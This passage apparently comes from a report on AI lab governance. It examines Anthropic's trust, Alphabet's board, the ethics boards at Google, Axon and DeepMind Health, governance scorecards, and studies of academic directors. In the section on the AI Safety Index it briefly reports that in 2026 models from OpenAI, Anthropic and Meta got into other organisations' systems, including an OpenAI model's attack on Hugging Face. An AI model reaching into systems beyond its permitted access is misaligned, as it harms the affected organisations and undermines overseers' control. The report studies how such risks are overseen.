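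Anthropic's announcements suggest how it would reply. Daniela Amodei, its president, praised Stubbs for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", and Bernanke is to advise on the economic effects of AI, a large part of what the trust is supposed to consider. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology, so he has practice at giving officials independent technical opinions. Trustees also choose directors and don't review models, which arguably requires good judgement of people more than knowledge of machine learning.

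This reply would be stronger if the directors had the missing expertise, but Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan don't have it either. The people at Anthropic best able to judge a safety test are therefore the founders and their employees, whom the trust exists to check. Outside testers could help the trust, but only if it saw their findings before a release. Mowshowitz read the registration statement as committing Anthropic to having such evaluators inside the company. It would also help to have a trustee who understood the findings well enough to recognize alarming ones.

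### Alphabet's two scientists

Alphabet's directors oversee both Google's large stake in Anthropic and one of Anthropic's main rivals. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement*, sent to shareholders before the annual meeting in June, listed ten nominees for director. They were the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the chief executive Sundar Pichai, John Hennessy, Frances Arnold, and five people mostly from finance and venture capital: Marty Chávez, John Doerr, Roger Ferguson, Ram Shriram and Robin Washington.

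Hennessy and Arnold know more science than anyone the trust has appointed to Anthropic's board. Hennessy, who still chairs Alphabet's board, is known for designing computer processors. Arnold won the Nobel Prize for evolving enzymes in the laboratory, and could judge better than most directors whether a model's advice on making a dangerous protein would work.

Hennessy joined Google's board in 2004, long before Pichai ran the company, so he is not a co-opted director by Coles and colleagues' measure. But Page and Brin, who matter more at Alphabet than any chief executive, were at the company before him. They founded Google as graduate students at Stanford, where Hennessy was then a senior figure.

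Alphabet has no known equivalent of OpenAI's safety committee. Its *Audit Committee* charter makes the committee responsible for reviewing "major risk exposures" with management, along with the steps the company takes to prevent and detect them. In October 2025 the board added a Risk & Compliance Committee, which Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026) lists as an improvement to risk oversight. To settle a shareholder lawsuit about antitrust violations, Alphabet had agreed to create such a committee, so AI was probably not the main reason for it. A dangerous model could plausibly be reviewed by either committee, the full board, or none of them.

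A shareholder proposal in June 2026 would have added AI oversight to the charter of Alphabet's audit committee, which suggests that its backers thought the responsibility was unclear. It received 3.7% of the vote and would have lost heavily even without the founders' votes. Most outside investors either trusted the existing arrangements or saw little value in changing a charter.

Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* allow any director to attend any committee's meetings, so Hennessy and Arnold could follow AI risk in every committee, provided they knew when it would be discussed. The board has only a few meetings a year to cover AI safety along with a search engine, a cloud business and a driverless car company.

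### What founder control leaves the board able to do

Page and Brin have long held a little over half of Alphabet's votes together, through shares that carry ten votes each. In June 2026 a proposal to give every share one vote failed with 31% of the vote. If the founders voted against it, most of the other votes must have been in favour.

On the board, however, Page and Brin have two votes out of ten. The board chooses the chief executive, so the seven directors other than the founders and Pichai could legally order Pichai to hold back a model, or dismiss him if he refused. The founders could then replace those directors at the next annual election. The board can therefore defy the founders for months at most, which might be long enough to fix a dangerous model but not to change how the company develops the next one. It is also unlikely to try, because directors who want to stay will settle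 a disagreement with the founders before a vote.

Anthropic's board is better protected from its founders than Alphabet's. Anthropic's founders can't remove the trust's directors at an annual meeting, and they need the staff's support to block the trust on the one seat open to challenge. If four directors chosen by the trust agreed to delay a model, the founders couldn't reverse the decision by a vote. But for much of 2026 the board had only three directors chosen by the trust, and they would have needed the support of a director the trust hadn't chosen to delay a model.

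The two companies differ less in what their overseers are likely to find out, because managers prepare most of what both Anthropic's trustees and Alphabet's directors see. The trustees have a slight advantage, since Anthropic works only on AI and has at least promised to send them its safety evidence. Alphabet's board probably understands safety evidence better, because the scientists on it can question an engineer in the meeting where the directors vote. At Anthropic, Stubbs would have to persuade a director to ask the question for him.

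Willingness to act is harder to compare. The scientists on Alphabet's board own its stock, but delaying one model would barely affect a company that earns most of its money from advertising. Anthropic's trustees cannot own shares in the company, but the ban does not cover everyone who votes on their behalf or alongside them. Anthropic also depends almost entirely on its models, so its directors, whoever appointed them, would feel more pressure to release one than Alphabet's would.

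A long pause would quickly test that. According to Zinner, Anthropic had about $71 billion in contractual payments due in the year from the end of September 2026, mostly for computing. Its suppliers include shareholders such as Google, which have no general vote but do have contracts. Microsoft showed in 2023 how much a partner without a board seat can influence a dispute, but Zinner found no sign that suppliers had used their contracts to press Anthropic. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so its directors could order a pause and still pay its bills for at least the first year.

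## Advisory ethics boards made up largely of academics

An advisory ethics board cannot bind the company with its votes, unlike OpenAI's safety committee, Anthropic's trustees and Alphabet's directors. Technology companies have often recruited professors for such boards and paid them little or nothing. The three boards described below give some idea of what academics can achieve without shares or formal power, although only one had an academic majority.

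| | Google's council (2019) | Axon's board (2018–2022) | DeepMind Health's reviewers (2016–2018) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Eight, including five academics | Eleven, later twelve: academics, police officials, lawyers and campaigners | Nine at first, mostly from medicine, technology and public policy |
| Task | Discuss hard cases under Google's AI principles | Advise on AI products for the police | Examine DeepMind's health work and report on it every year |
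| Pay | None | $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each full meeting | None at first |
| How it ended | Google closed it after nine days | Nine members resigned | DeepMind's health team moved to Google |

### Google's council

In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) announced Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and Google would then publish a summary. Its academic members included Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy, and Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had worked on AI ethics since the 1990s. Walker did not say what internal information members would see or whether Google would have to respond to their advice.

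Google's choice of members prompted a protest letter that almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others had signed within a week, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). They objected mainly to Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whom they accused of hostility to transgender people and other groups. Acquisti resigned, saying in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* that the council was not "the right forum" for this work. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

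The council never gave any advice, so its collapse can't show whether Google would have listened. Piper (2019) reported the closure for Vox in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. In a passage quoted in AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*, Piper called membership an "unpaid, toothless position" and doubted that anyone could understand Google's work in four meetings. Both criticisms would have applied equally to a council of eight uncontroversial members.

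### How Axon's board worked

Axon makes Taser stun guns and most of the body cameras American police wear. It set up its AI ethics board in 2018 to advise on new products, "not to formally approve" them, according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon chose the first members, who then suggested others. Members who attended both full meetings in a year received $15,000 plus travel costs, though some refused the money or gave it to charity. The published terms don't mention payment in shares.

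The board was unusually well informed. Members sent written questions to Axon's engineers and, by their own account in 2019, always got an answer. Employees could take ethical concerns to a designated board member without being named. Axon's presentations took up most of the early meetings, so the board got the company to send briefings in advance. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, drafted agendas and did research for the board, and Axon covered some of the cost. This part-time board probably met the first two of the four conditions of oversight, learning of problems and understanding them, better than OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

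Axon's ethics board also changed some products. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology made more mistakes with women and people of colour. According to the Policing Project's *Policing Tech / Axon AI Ethics Board*, Axon agreed not to develop face matching given the state of the technology. The company later accepted nearly all of the board's recommendations on a licence-plate reader for police cars, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. These were real concessions, but the one on face recognition may have required little change, since Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product at the time.

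### The vote on armed drones

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to mount a Taser on drones and robots, a project it called ION. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023), an account by the members who later resigned, describes more than a year of work on the idea. The board considered only one use, against an armed person whom police might otherwise shoot. A Taser works only within 25 feet, so officers facing someone with a weapon often use a gun instead.

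Axon's ethics board designed a trial of an armed drone with the strictest safeguards it could think of. A human would have to make every decision to fire, the drone would stay locked until a supervisor approved, and local lawmakers would have to authorise the trial. In May 2022, the board voted eight to four against Axon going ahead even on those terms.

The four supporters thought a trial in a few cities was justified, given that American police were shooting and killing more than a thousand people a year. The majority did not trust the safeguards to work in real police departments. The US has about 18,000 departments, and their quality varies widely. Many don't enforce their own rules, and officers dismissed from one often find work at another. This judgement was more about the police than about drones, and the lawyers and campaigners on the board were at least as well placed to make it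 as the computer scientists.

Less than three weeks later, before the board had explained its vote to Axon, the company's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much bigger plan to keep Taser drones in schools, guided by networks of surveillance cameras. A gunman had just killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never evaluated this use of the drones. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, said he had "begged" Smith to consult it before going public.

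Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they accepted that Axon was free to reject their advice, but objected that it had broken its commitment to consult them. They also opposed the surveillance and thought the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. At least one of the nine, the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the original trial, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*, so the resignations did not come only from the majority that Axon had ignored.

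### What Axon did after the pause

Axon halted the project as the members left, MPR News reported in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Smith now described the school drone as "an idea, not a product" in a statement that Police Magazine published.

The pause did not last long. In January 2023 Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies at an Axon conference, and the company was still discussing Taser drones with schools. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can distract people with a noise as loud as a rifle. By September Axon was telling The Markup that it was still exploring the Taser drone in its research programme but had nothing for sale. Axon has since moved much further into drones. In November 2026 it agreed to become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States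 and Canada, in a deal worth $1.2 billion (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*), though this is not evidence that Axon plans to arm them.

Axon also replaced the board with one that looks weaker. Its Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, formed in September 2022, is led by an Axon executive. Its academics and community leaders review a limited number of products a year. The Markup found no public reports from the council or copy of its operating principles, and the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website.

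The agreement on face recognition lasted six years. In December 2025 Axon began testing the technology on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, the Daily Herald reported. Smith called the test "early-stage field research". The technology had presumably improved since 2019, as the board had required, but the board had also wanted open public debate before any police force used it, and Friedman complained that there had been too little.

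### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind's health division appointed its independent reviewers in 2016, after an outcry over a deal that gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients of the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals. DeepMind was using the data for Streams, an app that alerts doctors to kidney injury. Julian Huppert, a former MP and Cambridge scientist, chaired the panel, and its other members included the editor of *The Lancet* and a venture capitalist. The reviewers had a budget to commission their own investigations and used it to have specialists test DeepMind's data security.

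The panel published critical reports in 2017 and 2018. In the first, it criticised DeepMind's original agreement with the Royal Free as unclear. In the second, it pressed DeepMind to explain its business model and its relationship with its parent, Alphabet, and warned that DeepMind could gain too much power over the health service. Britain's data protection regulator, not the panel, ruled in 2017 that the hospitals had broken the law by sharing the records.

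In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. Huppert's panel had just been asking how independent of Google the health work was. The panel ended because, after the reorganisation, the division it had been reviewing no longer existed in the same form, not because anyone dismissed the reviewers for their criticism.

### Five design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces when it creates one.

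- **Responsibilities.** A board could advise the directors, oversee releases, help to assess risks, review how the company manages them, interpret its ethical principles or receive reports from whistleblowers.
- **Legal structure.** An internal board learns more easily what is going on, but managers can disband it. An external one can have a contract that binds the company.
- **Membership.** The company must settle how people join and leave, how many there are, what they know, how much time they give and what they earn.
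- **Decision rule.** This covers majorities, the minimum attendance for a vote, who can call an urgent meeting, and whether decisions are binding.
- **Resources.** A board needs money, information and access to outside experts.

Google's council failed because of who was on it. Schuett and colleagues suggest having a formation committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members, which might have prevented the protest. The council's few meetings and lack of a stated right to information would probably have caused problems later.

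Axon had made most of these choices well. Its board had a clear job, varied members, staff and good information. The weak point was the decision rule, because Axon could ignore the board's vote and faced no legal penalty for breaking its promise to consult. A contract could have made that promise enforceable without giving the board a veto, for example by requiring Axon to wait 30 days after receiving the board's written advice before announcing a weapon. Smith could still have gone ahead after the wait, but he couldn't have announced the weapon so soon after the Uvalde shooting.

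The DeepMind Health panel's problem was its legal structure, since it depended on a division that its owner could reorganise. NASA's safety advisory panel is better protected than one that relies on a company's promise, because Congress created it by law.

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for the board several years in advance through a trust, so the company can't easily cut the budget after a decision it dislikes. A company can still break a binding contract and accept the legal consequences, which a lab might think worthwhile if a rival were about to release a similar model.

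### What members can do by resigning

Axon's ethics board voted against a small trial of Taser drones, but the company then announced a larger project. Nine board members resigned, and Axon halted the project within days. Public criticism was also growing, so the resignations may not have been the only cause, but they had more effect than the vote.

After June 2022, the former board members had no access to Axon's plans and no say over its new council. They could still publish, and their January 2023 report makes a detailed case against armed police drones that other companies and lawmakers can use. Axon still returned to the idea that same month.

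The members could speak so freely only because Smith had already made the plan public. They had signed non-disclosure agreements covering unreleased products, and the agreements still applied after they left. If Axon had kept developing the drone in secret, they could have resigned but not explained why. An adviser to an AI lab who learned of a dangerous unreleased model could easily be in the same position. A lab that wants its advisers to be taken seriously could let them report a safety concern to a regulator or the board of directors at any time.

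Fama and Jensen's argument about reputation fits the Axon case well. Friedman said outsiders often attacked members for working with the company. After he left, people in the civil liberties and racial justice movements wrote to say he had been right both to do the work and to stop. Staying after Axon had bypassed the board would have damaged the reputations of members like him.

### Influence or public relations

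Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical principles or an ethics board mainly to look responsible. Several civil rights advocates turned down seats on Axon's ethics board in 2018, and some were put off by the non-disclosure agreements. Max Isaacs, a lawyer who worked with the board, told The Markup that relying on companies to set up such bodies was "a very problematic concept". Ryan Calo, one of the professors who resigned, said ethics needs law as "a backstop".

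Friedman and the other members had good reason to serve on Axon's ethics board, at least until 2022. No regulator reviewed Axon's products before they went on sale, and the board could ask for changes early, when changes were still cheap to make. The members said they had also persuaded Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. They probably would not have heard about such plans in time if they had not been on the board.

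Both sides can cite Axon's record. The company took advice on products it could change or postpone at modest cost, but ignored it on the armed drone, which Friedman called one of Smith's dreams. An advisory board at an AI lab might similarly secure better safeguards for a model but fail to delay the release the chief executive cares about most. Schuett and colleagues see these boards as an extra layer of defence and warn that other teams may check less carefully if they assume the board will catch mistakes.

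Piper proposed a test for Google's next ethics board that may be the simplest way to tell a useful board from a decorative one. The board would publish specific recommendations, and the company would say publicly whether it had followed them and why (quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee*, 2019).

AI labs have continued to create advisory groups. In April 2025 Anthropic formed a council of economists to advise on AI's effects on work and the economy. In October 2025 OpenAI set up an eight-member council on well-being, made up mostly of academics and clinicians who study mental health and technology, and said that the company remained responsible for its own decisions. Neither council can block a model's release.

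## Expert surveys and published scores of lab governance

Since 2023, researchers have surveyed experts on what an AI lab's board should look like and graded labs on what they publish about their own boards. This work is a good guide to what the labs have promised, but because outsiders can't attend board meetings, it reveals little about how directors behave when they have to consider a dangerous model.

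### What experts wanted in 2023

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do, and 51 (55.4%) replied. (Schuett also led the guide to designing ethics boards.) About half of the respondents worked at AI labs, and most of the others worked at universities, think tanks and nonprofits. They rated their agreement with 50 statements, 20 of them optional, so some drew fewer than 40 answers. Five of the statements concern boards.

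| AI labs should have | Answers | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A board committee that oversees risk management | 37 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| A chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| An internal audit team that reports to the board | 51 | 86.3% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside audits of their governance | 37 | 86.5% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| Background checks on directors, senior executives and key staff | 38 | 81.6% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

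In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, four in five experts supported a board risk committee, which was below the average agreement of 85.2% across all statements. Seven statements, including those on risk assessments before release and outside audits of models, reached 98%. The researchers suspected that their abstract wording had raised the figures. Experts who supported a risk committee, for example, could have had different things in mind, from a committee with the power to halt a release to one that only received an annual briefing.

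The survey also doesn't measure how many experts want safety specialists on boards, because respondents weren't asked to rate that idea. The paper's call for an "independent board of directors with technical AI safety expertise", with a mandate to put society's benefit above profit, comes from an appendix of practices that respondents thought the 50 rated statements had missed. Almost every practice in the appendix was suggested by only one person. None of the rated statements concerned directors' expertise, independence or shareholdings.

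The survey is now mostly of historical interest. The experts responded in April and May 2023, six months before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and a year before it created its Safety and Security Committee. Based on public information, the researchers believed that no lab then had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team, so the experts were endorsing an idea that none of them had seen tried at an AI lab. The researchers did not set out to recruit people from aviation or nuclear power, where board risk committees have a longer record, and they admitted that they had probably favoured experts they already knew.

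### How a sentence becomes a score

Many labs have since published safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describe how the labs will handle dangerous models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They drew 65 criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%.

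Governance makes up 25% of a company's total score. Within governance, decision-making counts for 25%, advice and challenge for 20%, audit for 20%, oversight for 20%, culture for 10% and transparency for 5%. Oversight is therefore worth 5% of the total score. Half of that depends on whether the board has a committee that oversees all decisions involving risk, and half on whether another body outside the board also oversees decisions.

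| Company | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Body outside the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| Naver (South Korea) | 18% | 90% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% |

The other five companies (Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Cohere) scored 10% or less on both items. G42 received no credit for its board but came second on governance, mainly because it described a risk committee of managers and promised yearly outside audits.

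Anthropic scored 75% on the trust item because its policy had the Long-Term Benefit Trust "consulted on policy changes and also provided with Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports" and gave the trustees advance notice of decisions to deploy models that needed stronger safeguards. On the researchers' scale, 75% means that a document covers the item in substantial detail with minor gaps. Averaging this with the 25% for the board committee gives Anthropic 50% for oversight. The trust item supplies 7.5 of Anthropic's 49 points for governance and about 1.9 of its 34 points overall. Without those few lines about the trust, Anthropic would have come second to OpenAI, which scored 33% overall.

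The score is based on passages about the reports that trustees receive, not about their more important power to elect directors. It also doesn't depend on how many trustees are safety researchers or whether the trust takes a week or five months to fill a vacant board seat.

The study covers the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. The old policy required the board to approve changes and consult the trust, so the arrangement that earned points in the study presumably also allowed this change. The trustees may have objected in private or found Anthropic's published reasons convincing.

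The two 90% scores are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI wrote that its committee could demand reports from management and that the board could reverse management's decisions. Naver wrote that its board or risk committee makes the final decision. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee has since asked for at least two formal delays, but the study does not show whether Naver's directors have ever overruled anyone. Google DeepMind's zero means only that its framework does not mention a board committee. Alphabet's audit and risk committees could count toward the score only if Google DeepMind wrote them into the framework.

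None of the governance items covers who the directors are, what they know, whether they own shares or who chose them. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether academics make better overseers, even if its scores are accurate.

### What scoring documents can and can't do

Stelling and colleagues acknowledged these limits. A careful company that publishes little can score below a careless one that writes well, and companies do not always keep their promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety report it had committed to publish. The criteria also reward having a process, regardless of its quality, so a company with a weak auditor can score as well as one with a good auditor.

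The researchers disclosed a conflict of interest. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came second on governance. A framework written with help from the people who set the test will tend to do well on it, but that does not make the score wrong, since G42's promises are unusually specific.

Document scores are better at showing when a company changes its promises. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that could review safety decisions. The next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", and the score fell. The councils may still meet, but outsiders can no longer ask whether a particular council approved a particular model. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which makes written promises more valuable but also gives companies a reason to write vaguer ones.

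A company that matched the best score on every governance item would reach 75%, while the median company scored 20%. The researchers concluded that good governance practices exist and most companies have not adopted them. That seems right, but a competent lawyer could copy the necessary passages from rivals' frameworks in a week, possibly without the directors' knowledge.

### The AI Safety Index

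The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, covers more than frameworks. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material, press reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside reviewers read the evidence for the areas they know, decide how much weight to give each indicator, and grade each company from A to F. The institute averages their grades and does not publish the individual ones.

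For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai received failing grades.

These grades depend less on boards than the heading suggests, because three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. The fourth covers the company's structure, and the evidence for it is thin. The whole entry for Google DeepMind is "For-profit company (part of Google)". The entry for Anthropic was carried over from the summer 2025 edition, so it left out the board majority that the trust had gained in April 2026 and lost in May. No entry assesses an individual director. The reviewers may have known more than the entries contained, but we can't tell from their grades.

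The written comments are more useful than the grades because they contain specific points that a director at any of these companies could raise at the next board meeting. The Future of Life Institute reported that it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. One criticism of OpenAI was that its leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and one criticism of Meta was that its framework gives the board no power over releases.

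Five of the seven reviewers are professors, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, so the Index is an example of academics overseeing labs from outside. They can be blunter than a director, but they see almost no confidential information and can't delay a model's release. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but one of them, Sneha Revanur, leads the advocacy group Encode. Encode's Nathan Calvin co-wrote the critical report on OpenAI's compliance with its agreements.

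### Why the rankings disagree, and why agreement proves little

Whether xAI or Meta scores higher on whistleblowing depends on what evidence the scorer uses. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave xAI 75% for a culture in which staff can speak up, because xAI promises in its framework to protect whistleblowers, and gave Meta 0%. The Future of Life Institute scored the quality of xAI's whistleblowing policy at 1.0 out of 10 and Meta's at 4.7. Meta had described its policy in the institute's questionnaire, which SaferAI's researchers did not use. The institute's reviewers still marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

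Both sources rank Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These findings are not independent. The field is small, and largely the same people have proposed, endorsed and applied the standards. SaferAI's criteria include many practices that the 2023 survey had found popular, and the Index uses SaferAI's indicators in its section on safety frameworks. Two of the Index's reviewers, Russell and Robert Trager, also took part in the survey.

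Taken at face value, the incidents of 2026 are the opposite of what the Index's grades would predict. By the autumn, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, three of the four companies with the highest overall grades, had all got into other organisations' systems. The reviewers could not have considered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because it happened after their evidence cut-off of 3 June.

This does not show that good grades are worthless. The top-ranked labs also build some of the most capable models, which can do more damage when something goes wrong. A lab that never tests its models' hacking ability can't have an accident like OpenAI's, though it may have a worse one later. Labs that disclose more will also appear to have more incidents. A fair comparison would require knowing how many risky tests each lab ran and how many failures it did not disclose, and it would still cover only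 nine companies.

xAI seems to fit the rankings better. It failed on governance, and reviewers also criticised it because people had used its Grok chatbot to produce sexual images of children on a large scale. But they knew about those images when they graded the company, so the match is no evidence that a governance grade can predict harm.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to assess with the document scores, because they rate what a company writes and not what it does. OpenAI scored 90% partly because its framework said the Safety and Security Committee would have "visibility into processes". If it turns out that nobody told the committee about the warning signs before the attack, the framework would still score 90%.

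## Statistical studies of professors, clinicians and other expert directors

Economists and health researchers have compared the records of thousands of companies and more than a hundred English hospital trusts to find out how different kinds of directors affect them. None of these studies covered AI labs, and few measured safety. Nearly all are observational, meaning that the researchers compared existing boards and did not assign directors at random. Such studies can show that two things go together more easily than they can show that one causes the other.

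### Companies with professors are different anyway

*Professors on the Board* (Cho, Jung and colleagues, 2017) covers companies in the S&P 1500 from 2003 to 2011. Of its 10,297 observations, each for one company in one year, 38.5% had at least one professor on the board. Companies with a professor averaged 0.86 on a rating of social responsibility, compared with 0.05 for those without.

The companies with professors on their boards were also larger and older, with sales typically about 80% higher and an average of 31 years on the stock market instead of 25. They had bigger boards with more women on them. Professors were also more common in health care, where 56% of the observations had one, than in computers, software and electronics, where 33% did. A large, old drug company can afford a donations programme whether or not a professor sits on its board. When Cho and colleagues adjusted for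 these differences, the gap shrank by almost three quarters, from 0.82 points to 0.23.

These studies face a selection problem because researchers can adjust only for what they can measure. A chief executive who cares about ethics may invite a professor onto the board and also treat the staff well, but researchers have no data on how much a chief executive cares. Professors also choose which boards to join, and someone with a good reputation may turn down a company that has a bad one. If safety researchers join only the AI labs they already trust, it will look as if their presence made those labs safer.

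### Professors and company performance

The best-known study of professors on boards is *Professors in the Boardroom and Their Impact on Corporate Governance* (Francis, Hasan and Wu, 2015), which covers the S&P 1500. In the version with data from 1998 to 2011, about 40% of the boards included academics. According to a 2014 summary that the investment firm Alpha Architect published under the same title, companies with academic directors had higher return on assets and a higher Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets.

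The companies with academic directors also made better acquisitions and had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Their managers made fewer of the discretionary accounting adjustments that can make profits look better. This last result is the most relevant to safety oversight, because a director who makes it harder to mislead people about profits might also make it harder to mislead them about safety, though the rules for accounting are far more settled than those for testing models. If the patent results bear on safety at all, they suggest that academics could make it worse, since a professor who helps a lab invent things faster may bring forward the day when it has a dangerous model.

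Only professors without administrative jobs, such as dean or university president, accounted for the link with performance. OpenAI's Zico Kolter would count as an administrator because he runs a department at Carnegie Mellon, but the finding applies more to someone like John Hennessy, who was running Stanford when he joined Google's board. Cho and colleagues counted the administrators in their own, overlapping sample, and most were presidents or deans. Presidents made up 24% of all the professors on boards, and department chairs only 4%.

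Other researchers have not found the same benefits. Cho and colleagues summarise several earlier studies. In one, academic directors had no effect on financial performance. In another, investors reacted when boards appointed other companies' chief executives but showed no clear reaction when they appointed professors.

Findings also differ on which professors help. An earlier abstract by Francis and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Academics on Corporate Boards Increase Profits* (2013), reports the largest benefit from those with business-related degrees. But a study of share prices that Cho and colleagues describe found that investors welcomed professors of science, medicine and engineering and were indifferent to business professors. Both could be right, since a share price on the day of an appointment reflects what investors expect rather than how the company later performs.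 Neither finding helps much in judging which directors would notice a flaw in a test for bioweapons knowledge.

### Professors and social responsibility

Cho and colleagues used a rating that is closer to the public interest than profit is. It subtracts a company's weaknesses in community giving, employee relations and diversity from its strengths, and scores in the sample ranged from −8 to 18. Having at least one professor on the board was associated with a score 0.23 points higher, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers also estimated the association for different kinds of professor. The table converts their estimates to show how much higher a company would score if professors of a given kind made up a tenth of its board.

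| Kind of professor | Higher score, in points | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All professors | 0.19 | Yes |
| Science, engineering or medicine | 0.31 | Yes |
| Business, economics or law | 0.12 | No |
| Without an administrative post | 0.23 | Yes |
| With an administrative post | 0.16 | Borderline |

These numbers are too weak to support Cho and colleagues' suggestion that business professors may be less ethical than professors in other fields. The estimates for scientists and business professors are both imprecise, and by a rough calculation from the published figures, the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

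To deal with selection, the researchers used an "instrument", a factor that makes a professor more likely to join a board but does not affect the company's rating in any other way. Their instrument was the share of a company's other directors who sat alongside a professor on another board, since those directors could recommend one. With this method the estimated effect became 26 times larger. A company that went from having no professors on its board to having a tenth of its seats held by professors would gain five rating points, or about two standard deviations, which is not believable for one part-time director. The instrument only weakly predicts whether a board has professors, and directors who sit on several boards probably affect the rating in other ways too, so the test doesn't resolve the selection problem.

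Cho and colleagues also found no clear evidence that ratings rose after a professor joined a board, as would be expected if professors raised them. They did find lower ratings in the years after a company lost its last professor. The professor may have been keeping standards up, or a company already losing interest in those standards may have let its professor go. The ratings also change slowly, so a small effect would be hard to see from one year to the next.

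The paper's most useful result for AI labs, covered in a single paragraph, comes from splitting the rating into strengths and weaknesses. Having professors on the board was associated with more strengths but not with significantly fewer weaknesses. The equivalent at a lab would be a board with professors that funds more safety research and publishes better reports than one without, but approves the same models on the same dates.

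### When China forced academics off boards

Removing professors from boards for reasons unrelated to the companies would mostly solve the selection problem. China's Ministry of Education did roughly that on 3 November 2015, when it issued a rule against university employees serving as directors of public companies. The rule was part of an anti-corruption campaign and mainly targeted senior university officials, but many companies read it strictly, and ordinary professors left as well. In *The value of academics*, Chen, Garel and Tourani-Rad counted 330 academic resignations in six months. There were 11 in October, the month before the rule, and 197 in December.

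Chen and colleagues then compared share prices over the three days around each resignation with what the market's movements would have predicted. Relative to that prediction, the shares fell by an average of 0.77%, compared with 0.10% for all resignations of independent directors between 2013 and 2017. Before the rule, share prices had not fallen in response to academics' resignations, probably because a company could find another academic. After the rule, companies replaced only 8% of departing academics with other academics, down from 22%.

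The market reaction to the rule itself is weaker evidence than it first appears. Share prices of companies with academic directors fell by 1.72% over three days, which the paper presents early on as a sign of the academics' value. But share prices of companies without academic directors fell by about 1.5% over the same period, so something else caused most of the fall. The difference between the two groups was 0.21 percentage points, or 0.46 when Chen and colleagues matched each company with a similar one.

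Over the next two years, return on assets at the companies that previously had academics on their boards fell by about one percentage point relative to the others. The typical company in the data earned a return of about 3%, and losing a single independent director seems unlikely to reduce a company's profitability by a third. Companies with academics may have differed from the rest in some way that began to matter in those years.

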